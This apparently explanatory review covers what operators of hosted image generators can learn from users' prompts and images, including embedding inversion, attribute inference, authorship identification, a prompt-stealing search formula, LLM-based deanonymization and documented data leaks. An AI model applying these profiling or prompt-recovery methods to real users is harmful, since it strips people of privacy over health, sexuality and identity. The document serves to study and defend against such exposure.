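# Protecting user prompts and generated images from the operators of cloud generative-AI services

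## What does a hosted image generator see?

A hosted image generator is an online service, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Midjourney, that makes pictures from written descriptions. The user types a prompt, often attaching a photo or two, and a model in a company's data centre produces the picture, which is sent back to the user. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

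Images are generated in data centres mostly because good models need more computing power than a phone has. *ObCLIP* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports about 159 trillion arithmetic operations for a single picture from SDXL, an open model from 2023 that is small by current standards. Whoever runs the data centre's machines can normally read the prompt, look at the uploaded photos and keep the finished picture. Here, "the operator" means the model company, the cloud host that rents it the machines, or the staff of either.

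Service terms and privacy law limit what operators may do with users' prompts and images. Engineers have also proposed technical limits, such as computing on encrypted prompts, doing part of the computation on the user's phone, or sealing the model inside hardware that its owner cannot inspect. These methods protect different kinds of data, and the service handles more kinds than a user might guess.

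### One request, start to finish

Suppose a woman uploads a photo of herself and types "portrait of a young woman in a hospital bed".

A user's phone encrypts her request before sending it. Somebody on the same wifi network or at her internet provider can usually tell which service she is using but cannot read the message. The protection ends at the operator's server, which holds the key for its end of the connection and has to decrypt the request because the model computes on the actual words and pixels. Wu and colleagues assume a secure connection but still treat the service provider as the adversary, which seems right. The operator also learns the time of the request, the account she is using (with an email address and perhaps a payment card) and the network address to which the server sends its replies, which often reveals her rough location.

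The service checks the request before the image model starts work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company's September 2026 account of that model's risks and safeguards, a language model first tests the request against OpenAI's policies. A second model then examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and later the finished picture. The operator therefore has verdicts on the request as well as the request itself, and the verdicts can outlast the request. OpenAI feeds its image monitor's analysis into the signals it uses to detect people who repeatedly seek help with biological weapons. It also has human reviewers working alongside the automated systems, and it suspends some accounts. These measures require the company to be able to connect pictures to accounts.

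The service may also add to the prompt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that searches the web and turns a basic prompt into a researched image. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, the model plans the composition before it generates the image. A nine-word prompt about a hospital patient might grow into a paragraph that describes a drip stand, a patterned gown and light from a ward window. The operator then holds a fuller description of the scene than the user wrote, plus any search queries the model issued.

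The next step depends on the kind of model. Most privacy experiments use diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture is left.

The first component is a text encoder $\mathcal{T}$, a neural network that turns the prompt $p$ into an array of numbers called the embedding, $c = \mathcal{T}(p)$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, the embedding is a grid of 77 by 768 numbers. The service also picks a seed, a number that a random-number generator uses to produce the starting noise $n$.

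The noise is smaller than the final picture because diffusion models of this type work on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image. Working on the latent takes far less computation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, about 16,000, while the picture has nearly 800,000 colour values. An image encoder compresses pictures into latents, and it can compress the woman's uploaded photo so that the model can work from her face.

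Now the denoising steps begin. At each one, a network looks at the current latent and predicts which part of it is noise. Researchers train that network by adding known noise to real images and penalising the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise they added. Wu and colleagues give the basic step; with the embedding written in, as Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, write it in their own formulas, it is

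$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,z$$

Here $x_t$ is the latent with $t$ steps still to go, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ is the network's prediction of the noise from the latent, the step number and the embedding. The number $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise for step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to that step. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise from the latent, scales the result up slightly, and adds a little fresh random noise $z$. The original method needed up to a thousand steps. Faster variants change the arithmetic and need fewer, with 25 in most of the experiments by Wu and colleagues and 8 for one streamlined model.

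The operator's machine holds every one of these intermediate latents. The first is pure noise and reveals nothing. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Diffusion Model Using Homomorphic Encryption*, class the later ones as sensitive because each step brings the latent closer to the final image. The content also settles early. When Wu and colleagues ran the opening steps of SDXL on a prompt for an elderly Caucasian woman and the rest on a prompt for a young African woman, they got the second woman only if her prompt had governed more than 80% of the process, so the first five of 25 steps were enough to decide who was in the picture.

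Finally an image decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the last latent into pixels. Li and colleagues write the whole pipeline in one line, with $\mathcal{R}$ for the run of denoising steps:

$$x = \mathcal{D}\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{T}(p),\, n)\big)$$

In this line, everything on the right except $p$ and $n$ stays fixed for a given version of a model. An operator that deletes the woman's picture but keeps her prompt, her photo and the seed can therefore run the same software again and get the picture back.

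Most people do not stop at one picture. ChatGPT users can edit over many turns, pin comments to parts of an image and draw sketches for the model to follow. Every turn adds to the record, and a correction such as "make her look less tired" or "put my name on the wristband" can reveal more than the original request did. OpenAI also attaches provenance metadata to the finished file and embeds an invisible watermark, so that people can later identify the picture as made with its tools.

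### Why sending the embedding is not a disguise

Some proposed protections run the text encoder on the user's phone and send only the embedding. This appears to hide the prompt, because the server receives a grid of decimals instead of words such as "hospital bed". Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2024. They focused on encrypting the latent and sent the embedding unencrypted, assuming that users choose their own text encoder, perhaps fine-tune it, and do not share it with the server. They call that assumption realistic.

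A server that receives only a text embedding can still find out what the prompt described, because the denoising network takes embeddings as input. The operator can draw its own starting noise, run the denoising steps on the user's embedding, and look at the result. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier scheme, Hybrid SD, which splits the denoising between cloud and phone to reduce the server's work. If the prompt describes a young woman in a hospital bed, the regenerated picture will show a different face and room because the noise differs, but it will still show a young woman in a hospital bed. The operator can also generate twenty such pictures and see what they have in common. A private, fine-tuned encoder does not help much, because the server's network must still be able to interpret the embedding to generate the user's picture.

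Recovering the words from an embedding takes more effort, but researchers have largely managed that too, with a technique called embedding inversion. To reconstruct the prompt behind an existing image, Li and colleagues started from an automatic caption and adjusted its embedding until the diffusion model's output came close to the image. To turn the adjusted embedding into a sentence, they trained one model to guess a text from an embedding, using pairs of texts and embeddings from the diffusion model's own encoder. They trained a second model to improve the guess in rounds, each time producing a better sentence from the target embedding, the current guess and the guess's own embedding.

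The method recovered text whose embedding scored 0.737 for agreement with the target, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The older approach, which replaces each part of the embedding with the nearest word in the vocabulary, scored 0.167. The tests used 100 images from each of four datasets, mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method also did well on SDXL-Turbo and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose design is closer to that of current models.

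A score of 0.737 does not mean word-for-word recovery. However, Li and colleagues estimated their embeddings from pictures, while an operator that receives the embedding straight from the user's phone has the exact one, which should make recovering the prompt easier. Wu and colleagues also point to three attacks on language-model embeddings, published between 2020 and 2025, that can reconstruct the original text or infer some of its sensitive details. An embedding that the operator can read should therefore be protected as carefully as the prompt itself.

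### How the services of late 2026 differ

The experiments so far, like most in this field, used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL. All three use a fairly small text encoder and a separate denoising network called a U-Net. The big services have moved away from that design in two directions.

FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs (2025) released in November 2025, still uses diffusion on latents, but with larger components. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) replaces the U-Net, and the text encoder is a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The training method is also different. Under "rectified flow", the network learns to predict a direction from noise towards an image, and each generation step moves the latent a short way in that direction. The overall structure is still recognisably the same. Hugging Face's *Diffusers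 documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, lists a text encoder, a denoising transformer, a scheduler that sets the steps, and an image encoder and decoder.

In other systems, the language model makes the picture itself. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike its older DALL·E, a diffusion model. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it, much as a chatbot produces text. Google's current image models appear to work this way too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a model built on the Gemini 3 Flash language model and gives its image output size in tokens, the small units in which language models process data.

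Outsiders have to guess at part of how these systems work. When GPT-4o's image generator came out, *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) could only speculate about how it turned its internal output into pixels. A year later, OpenAI declined to tell The Next Web whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a mixture, and its system card for Images 2.5 does not settle the question. The general method behind DALL·E 2 and 3 was public, but those models were due to be retired in May 2026.

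These designs don't reduce what the operator holds about the woman with the hospital portrait, and they probably increase it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image accepts up to a million tokens of text and images at once, so a request can include whole documents and many photos, and in a chat service the earlier conversation may shape the picture as well. Protections developed for Stable Diffusion may not carry over. Running the text encoder on the phone looks plausible with Stable Diffusion's small encoder but much less so with a 24-billion-parameter one. A model that generates images directly may have no separate embedding to send and no series of denoising steps to divide between phone and server. Results on Stable Diffusion should transfer best to services that run FLUX-style models, though with more computation. It is hard to be confident that they transfer to OpenAI's or Google's services without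 knowing how those are built.

### Who the operator is, and what a user might want from it

A hosted image generator often has several operators. OpenAI sells its image models to developers, who build them into shopping, marketing and media products. If the woman had used a small portrait app built this way, her photo would have passed through the app's developer and then OpenAI, on machines that may belong to another company. Each company has employees and probably contractors, and an intruder who breaks into any of them can see what its staff can see.

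Security researchers classify operators by how badly they might behave. Chen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both make the usual assumption, that the operator is honest-but-curious (Wu and colleagues call this "semi-honest"). Such an operator follows the agreed procedure and returns the right image, but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. It might save the embedding and regenerate the image from it, or compare a user's requests over several months.

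A malicious operator departs from the procedure. It might run different software from what it announced, return altered intermediate results to see how the user's device reacts, or secretly share data with a company that had promised to stay independent of it. A protection that works against an honest-but-curious operator can fail against a malicious one, so any claim of privacy depends on which kind of operator it assumes. Honest-but-curious is a reasonable description of a large firm with a reputation to lose, but a less reasonable description of all its employees, and it does not describe an intruder.

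Neither label quite fits the most common case, in which a company scans every picture under a published safety policy. The company is not attacking anybody, but it still reads the pictures. Whether a service could stop misuse without reading them is one of the harder questions in this area, because the checks that OpenAI describes require readable prompts and images.

Protection could mean different things for the woman in the example. She might want to hide the content, so that the operator never learns that the picture shows a hospital bed. She might want to hide only that the request came from her. Or she might accept that the operator sees both the content and her identity today, and want a limit on how long it keeps them. The law and each company's terms govern retention to varying degrees.

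Encrypting prompts, hiding the user's identity and deleting stored data are separate protections, and achieving one does little for the others. Even if a user's prompt were perfectly encrypted, the operator would still have a record that her account made forty pictures between two and four in the morning. An anonymous account would not help much if she uploaded a photo of her face, and even without a photo, prompts can reveal a good deal about the person typing them. A strict deletion rule does not stop an employee from looking at a picture before it is deleted, though it does mean that a thief who breaks in a year later will find nothing to take.

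## What can the operator infer about a person from prompts and images?

The woman in the hospital-bed example told the operator only that she wanted a picture of a young woman in hospital and wanted it to have her face. The operator would have to guess anything else, such as whether she is ill or has a second account. Researchers call this attribute inference, which means deducing a personal trait the user did not state. It works poorly on one short prompt and much better on a few months of prompts.

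### What people ask for

Outsiders rarely see private image requests, so most of the evidence comes from public ones. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in February and March 2026. Grok made a picture in about 51,000 of them. Using a vision-language model and human annotators, they estimated that about 3% of those conversations ended in a non-consensual sexualised image of a real person. Users typically asked for edits to a photo, often one small change at a time. About 60% of these conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, and 42% included a request to remove clothes or add nudity. Four in five of the targets looked like women, and 23% were private individuals rather than celebrities, politicians or professional content creators.

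That 3% covers only what people asked for in public and what Grok produced, so the share among private requests could be higher or lower. The anonymous forum 4chan gives some idea of what people want when nobody knows who they are. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 16,876 requests there for AI-made nude pictures, and 75% concerned people who were not celebrities. The study attributes this to users mostly picking somebody from their own social circle. An operator that receives such a request learns about the user's sexual interests and gets a photo of somebody who may never have used the service.

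Sexual content that involves no real person is also fairly common. DiffusionDB is a public dataset of 14 million images that people made from 1.8 million prompts in the Stable Diffusion channels of Discord, a group-chat service. *Leaky Diffusion* (Lepipas, Charalambides and colleagues, 2025), a study of what image generators reveal about their users, found that 115 of the dataset's 10,334 users, about 1%, had each made at least 100 images that a safety filter flagged, many of them nudes, even though they were working in a shared channel.

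Medical and political pictures are harder to count, but chat histories suggest how often such subjects come up. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled the 1.24 million messages and found personal information in 34.5%. Of these flagged messages, a quarter concerned work or education, 3.9% physical health (about 16,600 messages), 1.7% sex and dating, 1.5% political views and 1.4% mental health. The study did not separate image requests from other chats, but ChatGPT makes pictures inside the same conversations, so its operator holds both the text and the pictures.

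An operator can learn what users have stated without searching through raw text. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes how a conversational image-editing service learned from 120,000 real requests to suggest follow-up edits. Each record contained the latest picture, a label for the user's goal, and the user's request, which software had already rewritten to include whatever mattered from earlier turns. Links to the original pictures expire, so the developers copied the pictures they wanted to permanent storage. Filtering left 44,300 usable requests. This ordinary product work gave the company a summary of what each of those users had asked for.

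### What one request gives away

Uploaded photos probably reveal the most. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which vision-language models inferred people's demographics, location, social status and lifestyle from photos that seemed harmless, and built more detailed profiles when they could combine several photos. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared such models with human volunteers at guessing 12 private traits from posts with text and pictures. Traits that were easy for people were generally easy for the models, which worked far faster. Pictures helped most with visible traits. For traits that people tend to reveal in words, pictures sometimes added nothing or made the guesses worse. The profiles in that test were synthetic, so the exact scores may not carry over to real users' photos.

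For text, the closest evidence comes from chatbots. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Claude play 240 people discussing their troubles with a second model. Each simulated person had a profile drawn from a US health survey, and Claude was told to keep personal details private by default. A separate model then read each conversation and tried to fill in 21 facts about the person, from age and region to severity of depression. Between 33% and 41% of each profile was recoverable, or roughly seven to nine facts. When the model inferred a fact, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

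Wang and colleagues also report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health fact, which is expected because the conversations were about mental health. More interestingly, long conversations did not account for most of the exposure. Still, text from a language model playing a person may contain clearer hints than a real person's would.

An image prompt is weaker evidence about a person than a conversation, because it is usually shorter and because people ask for pictures of things that have nothing to do with them. A woman who asks for a picture of a hospital bed might be illustrating a novel or making a get-well card for her sister. The operator can't tell which from a nine-word prompt, but might be able to from an afternoon of her corrections to the same image.

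### The dementia experiment

How a person describes a scene could reveal some of their traits, whatever the scene is. Lepipas and colleagues tested this with dementia, using an existing medical dataset of manually transcribed recordings. In the recordings, 156 people, half of them with dementia, describe the Cookie Theft picture, a standard test drawing of a kitchen scene.

The researchers first turned each transcript into an embedding with CLIP, a model that places texts and pictures in one shared numerical space and supplies the text encoder for several versions of Stable Diffusion. A classifier trained on those embeddings told the two groups apart with 83% accuracy. They then used each transcript as a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings of the resulting pictures alone. It reached 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pictures from Latent Diffusion,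 an older model, gave 73%. Combining text and picture gave 80%, slightly worse than text alone.

A companion paper, *Understanding Dementia Speech Alignment with Diffusion-Based Image Generation* (Mansi, Lepipas and colleagues, 2025), examines where the signal comes from. Healthy speakers mentioned an average of 12.6 things, against 7.2 for speakers with dementia. Small details such as the tap and the stool mattered more for recognising pictures made from the healthy speakers' descriptions. Deleting filler words such as "um" and "uh" reduced the accuracy of detecting dementia from text only slightly, from 83% to 81%, but reduced accuracy from pictures from 75% to 62%, apparently because the fillers had changed what the image model drew.

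This result does not establish a working dementia detector. The test set had 48 people, so 75% means 36 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 61% and 85%. Lepipas and colleagues report the best of several classifiers, which tends to overstate accuracy on a set that small. The material was also transcribed speech about one shared picture, whereas people who type their prompts do not type "um", and they describe different things.

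The classifier's positive results would also be less reliable among a service's users than in the balanced test set, because a smaller share of users would have dementia. If 2% of 10,000 users had dementia and the classifier were 75% accurate for people with and without it, it would flag 150 of the 200 users who had the condition and 2,450 of the 9,800 who did not. Only about 6% of the people flagged would have dementia. Worryingly, an insurer or advertiser might still find such a list useful.

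Images from newer services may also reveal less about the user, because many of these services rewrite the prompt first. The operator would still have the original prompt, which is a better clue than the image.

### What a long history adds

After counting the personal details their volunteers had stated, Zaman and Garimella removed every message that stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then gave the rest of 1,057 people's message histories to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model well behind today's best, and asked it to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

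The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always answering with the most common group. When the model got a user's country or gender right, the first 5% of their history was typically enough. For age, the median was 70%. Among 212 Indian participants, the model scored 0.78 for education and 0.71 for religion, but only 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference.

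The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male and people who wrote fluent English as American. It took half of the women for men, placed nearly half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. So a woman who writes software has a fair chance of not being identified correctly, but the operator may then keep a wrong profile of her, which could affect the advertisements or offers she sees. The sample covers four countries, and a newer model might make fewer of these errors.

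Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, studied which parts of a user's post history reveal personal traits. Their system uses GPT-4o to extract people, places, jobs and other clues from each post, links them in a graph, and answers questions about the author, citing the posts. On the real Reddit histories of 208 users, it got sex right for 88.5% and age for 81%, counting an age range as right if it included the true age. On synthetic users with eight labelled traits, including income, occupation and place of birth, its accuracy was 87%.

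The system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts as evidence for a trait. Those posts alone were enough to infer the trait in 52% of cases, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A user who deletes half of her history at random will therefore often leave much of the evidence behind, and she is unlikely to know which posts matter.

Demographic facts seem easier to infer than personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared three language models' guesses with the personality questionnaires of 555 people who had talked about recent events in their lives. They concluded that the models were still limited at this task and urged caution about clinical uses. One of the three was GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, so the result may be out of date.

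All of these experiments used conversations or forum posts. A history of only image prompts would probably contain more fantasy subjects and fewer facts about jobs and families. But on a service that combines chat and images, the operator also has the conversations.

### Recognising a person by their prompts

*Leaky Diffusion*, by Lepipas and colleagues, mostly examines whether someone who sees an unsigned prompt or picture can tell who made it. The paper assumes an attacker who has a short list of targets, such as dissident artists who post political images under false names, and some earlier work by each. Lepipas and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 3,947 DiffusionDB authors who had written at least 100 prompts. They gave the attacker 70 labelled examples per author and tested it on other examples.

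The attack has three versions. With only the prompt text, the attacker turns each prompt into an embedding and trains a classifier to predict the author. With only the images, which Stable Diffusion 1 generated, the attacker trains the classifier on their CLIP embeddings. With both, the attacker joins the two embeddings end to end before training. The main measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the true author is among the classifier's five best guesses.

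| What the attacker sees | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses | Within five, sexual or otherwise unsafe images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Generated image | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Random guessing | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The 0.77 for text comes from the body of the paper, but an appendix lists 0.82 for what looks like the same set-up. By the appendix's figure, text identifies authors slightly better than images do, which makes sense because an image is generated from the text and loses some of its information. With 200 authors instead of 100, the combined attack still reached 0.86. With 1,500 prompts per author, the text attack reached 0.95, and a busy user of a commercial service could plausibly write that many in a year or two.

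Prompts can identify a person because they show what that person likes, even though they are short and always describe a picture, which leaves little room for a distinctive sentence style. Somebody who keeps asking for robots in the style of Egon Schiele will probably do so again, and few other people will. One of the better text classifiers recorded only which words a prompt contained, giving more weight to words that are rare in other people's prompts. The same habits show in the images, because a model that follows its prompt draws the recurring subject in the recurring style.

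Lepipas and colleagues plotted prompts from 50 authors on a two-dimensional map. The median distance was 24 between prompts by the same author and 52 between prompts by different authors. For images, the gap was smaller, with medians of 28 and 50. The mapping method distorts long distances, so these figures are better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.

In practice an attacker rarely knows that the author is on the list. Lepipas and colleagues therefore mixed in prompts by strangers and let a text classifier answer "none of these people". Its first guess was right 75% of the time with five strangers per target and 73% with twenty. With all 8,884 other available authors, about ninety per target, first-guess accuracy fell to 63% and top-5 accuracy to 70%. The paper's text gives first-guess accuracy as above 70% in every setting, but that is not true of the largest one.

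These accuracy scores also combine two kinds of error, failing to identify a target as the author of a prompt and attributing a stranger's prompt to a target. The first error protects a dissident artist, but the second could seriously harm the person wrongly blamed.

The attack probably looks stronger on this data than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. First, people refine a prompt by changing a few words, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some test prompts were probably close variants of training prompts. Second, the prompts date from 2022, when users packed them with style terms and artists' names to get good results from Stable Diffusion. People who write to ChatGPT in ordinary sentences may leave a different and possibly less distinctive pattern.

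The image attack seems to still work when the image model changes, at least among older models. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures identified the author of Latent Diffusion pictures within five guesses 54% of the time, and 80% of the time when trained on five pictures per prompt. Software that rewords prompts weakens the text attack but also makes the pictures worse.

### What this adds for an operator that already knows the customer

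A commercial operator already has the user's account details, so it does not need a classifier to identify who wrote a prompt. It could gain two other things.

The operator can infer traits that the user never mentioned. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference from activity traces as both central to personalisation and a growing privacy risk. Operators also have commercial reasons to make such inferences. Zaman and Garimella point to advertising in chat services, where a company could build a profile from the conversation without tracking users across other websites. Users can reread what they typed but cannot easily see what the company inferred from it, and the legal status of those inferences is less settled than that of the data users provided.

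An operator could also try to use prompts to link accounts that belong to the same person. Few people use image generators under their own names in public. Lepipas and colleagues checked the usernames of active members in four Reddit communities about image generators and classed fewer than 1% as real names. A person might keep one account for work and another for erotic art, or delete an account and open a new one.

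Recent language models are good at this kind of matching when the text contains facts about the writer's life. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts, with identifying details removed. The agent named 226 users correctly, got 25 wrong and mostly declined to answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

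In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a large pool of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the claimed matches were right, their method found 45% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method that did not use language models. On Reddit accounts that discussed films, it found only 2.8% at the same setting. Image prompts probably resemble film discussions more than career histories. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn page are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

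For most customers, an operator would not need prompts or images to link two accounts, because the payment card, device and network address do so more reliably. The content matters when the user has hidden those details. An operator might still recognise someone who connects through an anonymising network and pays in cash but writes the same sort of prompts as before. For the same reason, removing account names from old logs might not hide who the users are, since the prompts and images remain.

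### When only the picture remains

Some services might delete prompts sooner than images, and images are also shared without their prompts. Someone who has only the image could try to recover the prompt from it, but ordinary captioning software does this badly. Lepipas and colleagues ran three captioning models on 10,000 DiffusionDB images, and the best model's captions had an average embedding similarity of only 0.41 to the real prompts, where 1 is the maximum.

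More patient methods do better. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a search that needs no training. A captioning model first writes 400 different captions for the picture, and software pulls out the phrases that name objects or positions, such as "during a sunset". It adds a stock list of style terms. Then it ranks every candidate phrase $m$ by how much it improves the match between a basic caption $p_b$ and the picture $s$:

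$$\text{score}(m) = \cos\big(E_T(p_b + m),\, E_I(s)\big) - \cos\big(E_T(p_b),\, E_I(s)\big)$$

Here $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are. A phrase scores well if adding it to the caption brings the caption's embedding closer to the picture's. Finally, the search adds the best phrases one at a time. After each addition, it generates a new picture with a model on the attacker's own computer and keeps the phrase only if the new picture is closer to the target.

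Zhao and colleagues counted a recovered prompt as a success if its similarity to the true prompt exceeded 0.8. On 24 picture-and-prompt pairs from online prompt shops, made with Midjourney, DALL·E, Leonardo.ai and Stable Diffusion, the method succeeded in 54% to 63% of runs, depending on the local model. Asking GPT-4o to describe the picture succeeded in 27% to 33%. For a picture of two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall, the method recovered the two talking mice, an auditorium with an orchestra, and the hyperrealistic style. The sample is small, but the result is more likely to carry over to current services than most in this field, because the local models included FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the pictures came from several systems.

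A similarity of 0.8 could mean a large or small loss of privacy. *PROVE* (2026) notes that developers built these methods for purposes such as prompt engineering and tracing which model made a picture, and scored them on general similarity. If a recovered prompt correctly mentions the concert hall, the operator learns nothing that the picture did not already show. The sensitive part of a prompt is often something the image model could not draw, such as a friend's name or the words "for my custody hearing", and no search can recover it if it left no trace in the picture.

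The operator may still hold the seed used to generate an image, which gives it an advantage over someone who has only the image. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) argues that earlier methods of recovering prompts often get stuck because they ignore the seed, and that knowing it helps. An operator with the seed and the original model can test a guessed prompt by checking whether it reproduces the image. For prompt deletion to be effective, a company should therefore delete the seeds as well.

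## How have stored prompts and images reached other people?

People outside the operator have obtained stored prompts and images through databases left open on the internet, break-ins, a public feed, a copyright lawsuit and police investigations. The operator's employees and contractors may also look at them. Some of the best-documented cases involve chat services, which are relevant because ChatGPT and Meta AI generate images within ordinary conversations. Anyone who obtains the chat logs therefore probably gets the image prompts too.

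### Open databases and break-ins

In early 2025 Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, found an online database with no password or encryption. It belonged to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator that also swapped faces and made nude pictures. Fowler (2025), in *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach*, counted 93,485 images and text files in the database. The text files logged users' prompts with links to the resulting pictures. Nearly all the pictures in the sample Fowler viewed were explicit, and some appeared to show children. Others showed what looked like real people, whose photos users had probably uploaded for face swaps.

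Fowler notified the company, which never replied, but public access to the database was soon closed. A few days later the company's websites went offline. Fowler could not tell how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it, and thought only an internal audit could find out. The sample contained no names or account details, which gave users some protection but did not help the people in the uploaded photos, who may never have heard of GenNomis.

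*Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (2025) describes a larger collection that Fowler found that October. It held 1,099,985 images and videos, many of them sexual, from MagicEdit, an app for making and editing pictures. Anyone with a web browser could see all of them without logging in. Some files seemed to be unaltered photos of real people. MagicEdit's privacy policy had promised not to save images of real users' faces to the cloud. The photos may not have broken that promise, since they could show people other than the users, but a user who read the policy would hardly have expected such a collection.

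This time the operator replied, thanking Fowler and promising a full investigation. It closed the database, and by December its website and apps were unavailable. Fowler again could not establish how long the files had been exposed, or whether the company or a contractor ran the database. According to SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes*, several image generators used the same server. A user of one small app may therefore depend on the security of a company they have never heard of.

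Services that don't specialise in sexual pictures have also exposed users' files. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user* describes a misconfigured database behind an app called Video AI Art Generator & Maker. Researchers at Cybernews found 8.27 million media files in it, including about 2 million photos and videos that users had uploaded. The app's developer, Codeway, secured the database after the researchers told it about the problem, but another of its apps had similar flaws.

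In three other cases the leaked data included email addresses. The source for all three is Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their address appears in leaked data:

- Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) covers an "AI girlfriend" site that lost 1.9 million addresses alongside prompts for images. Many of the prompts were highly sexual, and many described child exploitation.
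- Have I Been Pwned's *KomikoAI Data Breach* (2026) concerns a comic generator. About a million addresses leaked in February 2026 with names, posts and prompts, and anyone holding the data can match individual prompts to individual addresses.
- Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) concerns another AI girlfriend service, which exposed about 106,000 people that April. The data included their prompts and links to the resulting pictures.

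Lepipas and colleagues recognised people by the style of their prompts, which requires a classifier and a list of suspects. Neither is necessary when prompts leak with email addresses, because many addresses contain the owner's name.

None of these six services is among the largest image generators, and four dealt largely in sexual content, so they are weak evidence about how well OpenAI or Google protects stored images. But they matter for people who want images the big companies refuse to make, because those people are likely to end up on a service like these.

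### Public feeds

Meta launched its Meta AI app in April 2025 with a "Discover" page, where anyone could see other users' pictures and conversations. Many posts were harmless requests for images and videos, such as one for a Maltese dog that becomes a lifeguard (404 Media, *Meta Invents New Way to Humiliate Users With Feed of People's Chats*). Others seemed to have been shared by mistake. The Mozilla Foundation's campaign page *Meta* (2025) describes people broadcasting medical information, work stress and calendar reminders.

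Meta said that chats were private by default and that users had to choose to post them. Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public*, a reprint of a BBC report, quotes an internet safety expert who considered this inadequate because some posts were easy to trace to the user's social media account. The report's examples include requests for pictures of scantily clad characters.

CPO Magazine reports that Meta responded by adding another warning. Users who tapped "Share" now saw a notice that anything they entered could become public, and had to tap "Post to feed" to continue. They could also delete their prompts in the app's settings. Mozilla wanted Meta to go further and notify everyone who had already posted. By 2026, according to Hart, a reporter at The Verge, the app had replaced the feed with AI-written articles. It is hard to say how many posts were accidental, because outsiders couldn't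 tell what people had intended.

Deleting a public post does not delete copies that other people have made. Researchers still have and study the DiffusionDB prompts, which people typed into public Discord channels in 2022.

### Staff and contractors

An outsider who finds an open database can report it, but customers can't see when an employee opens their pictures. The public usually learns of it only if the company or a whistleblower discloses it, so a shortage of published cases would be poor evidence that staff seldom look.

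Companies describe some of this access themselves. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 mentions human reviewers alongside automated checks. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (November 2025), OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, set out a plan for narrower access. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse or critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, vetted team of reviewers. He described this as part of a long-term roadmap that also includes encryption to keep messages unreadable even to OpenAI, so it does not show how many people can read a prompt today.

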